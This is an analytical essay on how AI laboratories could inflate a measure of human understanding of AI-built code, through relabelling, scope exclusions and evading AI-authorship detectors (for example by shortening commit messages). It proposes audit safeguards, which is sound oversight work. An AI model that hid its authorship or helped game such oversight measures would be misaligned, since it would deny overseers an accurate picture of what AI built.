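| Experiments | Labels work "experimental" to keep it out of scope | Filing a credible rape report as N100, so that it is not a recorded crime |
| Components | Declares a component obsolete after nobody can explain it, but keeps using it | Cancelling a recorded crime that probably happened |
| Components | Merges several that nobody understands | Recording three thefts as one |
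| Components | Splits those that someone understands | Adding offences that arrive already solved |

With code, the dispute would be about what the human did. A New York officer had to decide whether a suitcase was worth more than $1,000, and an auditor could at least compare the answer with a legal threshold, but no law defines "human-led". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which supplied the scale for Anthropic's automation index, offers one possible boundary. AI "collaborates" when it does large chunks of a task under close human direction, and "leads" when it does most of the task from a general request and a person supervises, corrects and approves the result.

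By that definition, AI can have led work that a person approved, so approval would not justify the laboratory's relabelling of its 300 components. But Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. An engineer who sent the code back twice before approving it could claim to have directed the work closely, and the records might not be enough to settle whether that was true.

Experiments are easier to leave out altogether. Suppose an agent runs 200 experiments overnight, and the team logs only the three with the best results. If someone can explain all three, the team scores 100 percent. If the log had included all 200 and nobody had looked at the other 197, the team would have scored 1.5 percent. The missing experiments matter even if they all failed, because three good results out of 200 may be luck. An auditor who starts from the log can't find them, just as an auditor who starts from crime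 reports can't find a robbery if an officer turned the victim away at the front desk without taking a report.

An indicator that required a laboratory to investigate every failed run would waste researchers' time. The honest solution might be to count the whole batch as one experiment and ask whether someone understands how the agent chose the best three. This also merges runs, so the same counting rule could make the measure more sensible or hide a gap in understanding, depending on what the team has to explain.

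Work can also move out of scope without anyone changing a label. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted research with its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell 59.2 percent the following week, while the computing power allocated to other models rose 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their work to models the restrictions did not cover.

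Nothing suggests that those researchers were evading the rule, which was meant to control one risky model. But staff might respond similarly to a comprehension rule that covered only "production" experiments. They could do more of their research in the exempt category, and the indicator could rise even if every label was accurate.

Components are harder to hide than experiments, because other software keeps using them. If a laboratory declares a component obsolete after a failed audit, records of its use may show that it is still running. It is harder to tell from police records whether a cancelled crime happened. But several of the 81st Precinct's hidden crimes came to light because Adrian Schoolcraft knew of people who had reported them, and a component has no victim who might ask why it is missing from the figures.

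Laboratories also have a reason to keep honest records, because engineers who don't understand a system may not be able to repair it when it fails. Heather Mac Donald made a similar argument about police commanders, and it has the same weakness here. A manager whose release depends on reaching 80 percent this month may care more about the target than about a possible failure next year.

### When AI builds almost everything

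The share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to about 26 percent in August, IT之家 reported. Anthropic says this delegation could eventually lead to an AI system that designs its own successor, though it does not consider that inevitable. If AI's share keeps growing, relabelling AI-led work as human-led will become less believable.

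Suppose 990 of the laboratory's 1,000 components are now AI-built and someone still understands 320 of those. The indicator is 32 percent. To reach 80 percent through the "human-led" label, the laboratory would have to relabel 590 components that nobody understands. Counting the 10 that people built, it would then be claiming that humans led 60 percent of the work, which few people would believe.

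The pressure would then fall on the decision about which AI-built components count. A rule that covered every chart and throwaway tool would be hard to defend, so the laboratory and its regulator might agree to count only "critical" components. Suppose an impartial engineer would call 500 of them critical, and someone understands 200 of those. The indicator would start at 40 percent. If the laboratory called 250 of the poorly understood ones "supporting" instead, the indicator would rise to 200 out of 250, or 80 percent.

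Those labels would be difficult to dispute because "critical" is partly a prediction about what would happen if a component failed. For example, a script that removes duplicate documents from training data might mistakenly remove most of the documents on some subject as well, and every model trained on the data may then perform worse on that subject. The laboratory may not discover the mistake until it has trained a model, and until then "supporting" would seem a reasonable label for the script.

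A narrower rule can still be better than a broad one. Engineers have limited time, and learning another 200 critical components would probably improve safety more than learning 200 charts. The indicator's rise from 40 to 80 percent would also reflect real learning, since the engineers would then understand 400 of the 500 critical components. The benefit depends on the list of critical components staying the same while they learn.

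Regulators may also have their own reasons to exclude the newest systems. American bank regulators have long expected banks to document and check the models they use for financial decisions. Bodkin and colleagues report that when the regulators revised their guidance in 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI because it was "novel and rapidly evolving". It is sensible not to apply old rules to a technology they may not fit, but a laboratory that excluded its newest components for the same reason would probably remove many of those its staff understood least.

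Eventually it may also be unclear whom an auditor should question. Boris Cherny wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic was moving towards a stage in which Claude starts most agents, hundreds or thousands of them run at once, and people step in only by exception. Bodkin and colleagues define a contribution as work for which some person or team is accountable. Read literally, that definition could exclude work that one AI system started and another approved. They intend whoever directed the work and accepted its results to be accountable for all of it, but a laboratory could satisfy that rule by naming an owner who has never read the code. That owner would fail an audit, but an indicator that counted components with a named owner as understood would still include the code.

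## Ways to stop the count from being redefined

A laboratory can raise a comprehension indicator by changing who gets credit for a component, whether it is in scope, or where one component ends and the next begins. No single safeguard prevents all three. The best evidence so far concerns credit, because open-source projects spent much of 2026 arguing about how to mark AI-written code.

### Recording authorship as the work is made

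Programmers who use Git, the most common system for tracking changes to code, can end a commit message with lines called trailers. Claude Code adds one that names Claude as co-author. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used this trailer to find 7,786,771 commits by 185,517 people over 13 months. The method takes almost no work, and Claude Code adds the trailer before anyone knows whether the code will pass an audit.

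Trailers are also easy to lose. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Claude Code users can replace the trailer with any text, and that Cursor, a rival tool, lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. OpenAI's Codex does not sign its commits, and *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found a marker on fewer than 2 percent of them. Honest teams can also lose trailers when they "squash" a pull request, which combines several commits into one with a new message. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) warns that the original trailers may not survive this.

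Incomplete labels can distort a trend as well as a total. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that 788 of 2,778 commits (28.4 percent) in an AI-assisted mathematics project carry an agent's name. At first, agents running on programmers' own computers committed under those programmers' names, with nothing in the commit message to identify the agent. The true share is therefore higher, and a chart of the agents' share over time would probably exaggerate its growth.

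Many projects ask contributors to disclose their own AI use. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) examined 281 AI policies and found that 48.8 percent required disclosure, with no common format. Some projects ask for a trailer in the commit message, while others forbid the co-author trailer that coding agents add by default. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) quotes one project that requires disclosure, one that only encourages it, and one that tells contributors it is unnecessary.

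Compliance is low even where the rule is clear. In 2026, the Linux kernel project introduced an "Assisted-by" tag for AI-assisted changes to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, counted the tags in one version, and Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) gives a figure for the next. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) measured disclosure in 19 scientific projects.

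| Projects | Do they ask for disclosure? | Share that disclosed AI use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linux 7.2, first release candidate | Yes | About 5% of commits |
| Linux 7.3, up to the seventh release candidate | Yes | About 10% of commits |
| Eight general scientific projects, 2026 | All eight | 4.56% of pull requests in the median project |
| Eleven quantum computing projects, 2026 | Three of the eleven | 0.43% of pull requests in the median project |

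Actual use is almost certainly higher. Linuxiac reports that many kernel contributors did not know about the tag and that others deliberately left it out. Corbet wrote in July that at least one maintainer removed the tags before accepting changes. One person's habits can also dominate a project's figure. In one of the scientific projects, half of the 2026 commits disclosed AI use, but one maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145.

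A more detailed record would cover individual lines. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft open format, labels each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can link the range to the conversation that produced it. It can store a fingerprint of the text so that the label follows code moved to another file. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), the consultancy's April assessment of the format, reported early interest from teams. But each team has to decide how to store the records and how to handle them when it merges or reorders commits, which is when trailers tend to disappear. The format also sets no minimum human or AI contribution for "mixed" lines, so a laboratory that counted only "AI" lines could still shorten its list by lightly editing them.

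A laboratory should be able to keep better records than an open-source project, because it controls its employees' tools and can log every agent session on its own servers. An engineer might delete a trailer but could not easily delete the log. But even a perfect log would record only who wrote the code, not whether anyone understands it. Jori Koolstra (2026) made a related point about the kernel's tag, arguing that reviewers need to know what the AI did more than whether someone used one.

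### Recognising AI-written code without a label

If the labels are missing or doubtful, an auditor could try to recognise AI-written code from its content. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the agents' signatures and trained software to tell agents' commits from people's. Given one random commit of each kind, the best detector ranked the agent's higher about 86 percent of the time. It did much worse at picking out agents' work from ordinary repositories, where agents had signed only 5.9 percent of commits. For every 10,000 commits, its results are roughly as follows.

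| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 590 commits signed by agents | 293 | 297 |
| 9,410 other commits | 590 | 8,820 |

The detector missed half of the agents' commits, and two-thirds of the commits it flagged had no agent's signature. Some of those 590 apparent mistakes may be unsigned AI work, so the detector could be more accurate than it looks, but these data cannot show by how much.

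The detectors relied mostly on the commit message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's message in the same repository. When the researchers compared commits of similar size, two detectors ranked Claude Code's commit above a person's only 54 and 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An engineer could probably evade such a detector by asking the agent for shorter messages. *AICD Bench* (2026) tested detectors on two million code samples from 77 generators and found that they also perform poorly on unfamiliar material.

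The detector would be even less useful for checking a "human-built" label in a laboratory where AI writes most of the code. If AI wrote 8,000 of 10,000 commits and the detector made errors at the same rates, it would leave about 5,900 commits unflagged, and AI would have written 68 percent of those. Horikawa and colleagues recommend recording authorship when the commit is made and using detectors only to decide which commits to review first.

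### Counting every component, whoever built it

Disputes over authorship would matter less if a comprehension indicator covered all components, regardless of who or what wrote them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued for a similar principle in the debate over the kernel's tag, saying that developers should understand their code whatever tools they used to write it.

In the laboratory with 1,000 components, someone understands 320 of the 800 that AI built. Suppose someone also understands 180 of the 200 that people built. The overall figure is then 500 out of 1,000, or 50 percent, and relabeling components as AI-built or human-built doesn't change it.

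| Step | AI-built components only | All components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original labels | 320 of 800 (40%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| 300 that nobody understands become "human-led" | 320 of 500 (64%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| 100 more become "experimental" and leave the scope | 320 of 400 (80%) | 500 of 900 (56%) |

The wider denominator makes the second step useless, but the third still works. To reach 80 percent, the laboratory would have to exclude 375 components that nobody understands, leaving 500 understood out of 625. Excluding 375 is more conspicuous than excluding 100, but the laboratory wouldn't have to understand any more components.

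A better rule would count any component that runs in a product, or in the training of a model that the laboratory keeps, even if someone has called it experimental. The laboratory's computers log what they run, so an auditor could compare the logs with the list. Someone would still have to decide whether to count work that runs once but influences a decision, such as a script that produces an important experimental result.

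Splitting components that people understand would still raise the figure. Weighting each component by its number of lines would prevent this, because splitting a file barely changes the total number of lines. But it would give verbose code more weight, and AI tends to write more lines for the same task.

The overall figure of 50 percent also hides that someone in this laboratory understands 90 percent of the human-built components but only 40 percent of the AI-built ones. The FBI accepted a similar loss of detail when it began to count every larceny, since a $5 theft then added as much to the total as a $5,000 one. The laboratory could publish the two separate percentages as well, as long as no target depends on them.

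### Sampling the items left out

An auditor who checks only the items in a count will miss any that someone wrongly removed. Two studies of AI-written code illustrate this. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes a hand check of 500 commits labelled as agents' work, and all 500 labels were right. But Horikawa and colleagues report explicit signs of an agent in 5.0 percent of the 6,618 pull requests labelled as human in a widely used collection. The two checks used different data, so the comparison is loose, but a check of the included items can find no errors even when there are hundreds among the excluded ones.

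A laboratory should therefore list everything it excludes, with the reason, and let an outsider draw a random sample. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 60 is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Wholesale relabelling is much easier to catch. If 300 of 400 exclusions were wrong, checking three at random would find at least one of the wrong ones about 98 percent of the time.

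Measuring the error rate takes more work than finding an error. If 3 of 60 sampled labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 percent. To estimate a rate of about 5 percent to within 2 percentage points, an auditor would need to check about 456 items from a very long list, or about 213 from a list of 400. Each check may require reading code and questioning an engineer, so it makes sense to start with a small sample and draw a larger one only if the first contains errors.

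A laboratory could hide wrong exclusions from a small sample by padding the list of exclusions. Suppose 20 of its 400 exclusions are wrong, and it adds 10,000 charts that nobody would expect it to include. The error rate falls from 5 percent to 0.2 percent, and a sample of 60 now has only about an 11 percent chance of finding an error. The auditor can respond by sampling each category separately, or by drawing more of the sample from components that other software depends on.

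Items missing from both lists are harder to detect. English inspectors found unrecorded crimes by comparing calls to the police with crime records, and an auditor could compare the jobs run on a laboratory's computers with its experiment log. Publishing the full list of exclusions might also reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, so a laboratory could give the list to the auditor in confidence and publish only the number of exclusions for each reason.

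### Looking for a pile-up beside the threshold

When a rule has a numerical cutoff, manipulation may leave too many cases just on the favourable side and too few on the other, a pattern economists call bunching. Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello used bunching to study Florida Highway Patrol speeding tickets in *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021). The fine increases at 10 miles per hour over the limit, and the tickets showed a large spike at exactly 9. Some officers wrote hardly any tickets at 9, so drivers' actual speeds could not explain the spike. Other officers were recording lower speeds as a favour, more often for white drivers than for minority drivers.

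An auditor could apply the same test to Anthropic's rule that code stops counting as Claude's once developers have changed more than 20 percent of it. Suppose a laboratory with a similar rule has about 40 files at each percentage point of change, but only 15 at each of the two points just below the line and 90 at the point just above it. That leaves about 50 files missing below the line and 50 extra above it. The auditor can't tell which 50 of the 90 someone moved across the line, but has only those 90 to examine.

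The test takes little work if the laboratory keeps the underlying percentage as well as the label, but it can produce false alarms. Shops sell many laptops for $999, so honest officers would record a cluster of thefts just below New York's $1,000 felony line. Comparing the records with those from before the threshold existed, or from a place that uses a different threshold, would help to distinguish the effect of pricing from manipulation. Reading the files, as the auditors did in Washington with thefts valued near $50, is better still.

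People who know about the test can also evade it by keeping their numbers well away from the threshold. An officer can value a $1,200 laptop at $700 instead of $999, and a programmer can have an AI rewrite half a file instead of a fifth. The test needs hundreds of items and a numerical threshold. It can't detect misuse of a label like "human-led", which has no number, and it would reveal little about California's computing threshold, because each developer trains only a few models near it.

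### Freezing the definition

Changing a definition can make a count rise or fall as if the world had changed. In March 2026 Microsoft added a feature to its code editor, VS Code, that could credit its AI tool Copilot as a co-author of commits, and in April it turned the feature on by default. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that the editor then credited Copilot even on commits written without it. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, according to TechRadar. Anyone counting Copilot's co-author credits in those weeks could have mistaken the new default for a surge in AI-written code.

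A laboratory should therefore fix its definitions in advance and, if it has to change one, publish the old and new series side by side. Suppose it starts with 320 of 800 AI-built components understood, or 40 percent, and its engineers come to understand 40 more. A new definition then excludes 300 components that nobody understands. The new figure is 360 out of 500, or 72 percent, and the old one is 360 out of 800, or 45 percent. Readers who see both series will know that understanding rose by 5 percentage points and that the new definition added the other 27.

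The laboratory must label everything twice while the two series overlap. It must also keep records of each component, because nobody can recalculate an old series from a published percentage. It takes less work to follow the same 800 components for a year and remove one only after checking that nothing still uses it. This prevents relabelling from changing the result, but it leaves out anything the laboratory builds during that year.

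A fixed definition can become outdated quickly. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy, 84 of them created in 2026, and maintainers had already revised half. A laboratory that could never revise its definition might end up measuring a distinction that no longer matters.

Staff can also apply the same words differently from one year to the next, which side-by-side series would not reveal. To check for this, a laboratory could ask staff to relabel a few dozen old components each year without seeing the earlier labels. If many more are now labelled "human-led", staff are applying the label more loosely than before.

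### Keeping the labels away from the people they affect

Washington's police department had a unit of civilians and officers from outside the patrol chain of command that checked how crimes were classified, but the department later disbanded it. A laboratory could similarly give the labelling to people whose bonuses and release dates do not depend on the result.

The kernel's tag shows why it is hard to rely on the people affected, since contributors labelled their own work and an honest label could bring a more sceptical review. In an exchange quoted in Lorenzo's reply on the kernel mailing list, Laurent Pinchart hoped that contributors who knew the rule would follow it "even if it incurs a penalty". Another developer wanted to drop the tag because nobody could enforce it.

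Automatic labels take the decision away from the contributor, but whoever writes the labelling software may also have an interest in the result. Microsoft's editor gave extra credit to Microsoft's own AI tool. The kernel developer Christian Brauner complained that tags naming particular models had turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies. An AI laboratory that labels its own code with its own tool has a similar conflict of interest, so an outsider should check both the labels and the matching rules.

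Independent labellers will still disagree. Two of the researchers on the policy study, neither of whom had anything to gain, separately classified 30 documents and agreed on 162 of 180 decisions, or 90 percent. A laboratory's labels could likewise differ from an auditor's on 10 percent of decisions without any gaming. It would be more suspicious if nearly all of the differences raised the laboratory's score.

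Outsiders also cost more and know less about the code. They may have to rely on a description written by the team under review, which could leave out the agent's part in the work. Random checks of these descriptions against the session logs would reduce this risk. The laboratory should also not be free to replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

### Dropping the target altogether

Another option is to remove the reason for gaming the count by not setting a target. Under Campbell's law, a number should be corrupted less when less depends on it, and a team with no percentage to reach gains little by relabelling its work. The effort that would have gone into audits and duplicate series could go into studying the code.

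The kernel's developers chose something close to this. Corbet had argued in July that they should enforce the tag or drop it, because "A rule that everybody ignores is less than useful." Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that they decided to drop it when they met in Prague on 8 October. The current version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, no longer mentions the tag but still requires a person to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

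Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a change, according to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Contributors can explain this in the cover letter for a set of changes rather than in the permanent record. Reviewers then have the information when they need it, and nobody has a published share to improve. But LPAR objects that if serious defects appear later, it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code caused them.

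The police evidence suggests that errors would persist without a target. Crime recording in England and Wales was still poor two years after national targets ended, partly because some officers did not know the rules. In New York, some officers knew of altered reports even before Compstat. Programmers would likewise still forget trailers and lose them when squashing commits.

Supporters of dropping targets can fairly say that England never properly tried it, because local managers kept their own targets. But crime recording there got worse after regular outside audits ended, so removing audits looks riskier than keeping targets.

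A laboratory could instead drop the percentage and keep the audits. Under Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audit, a team that failed would have to pause its release, and could not offset one component that nobody understands with four that people do. The team would still have a reason to keep that component off the auditors' list, so someone would have to keep sampling the components the laboratory leaves out.
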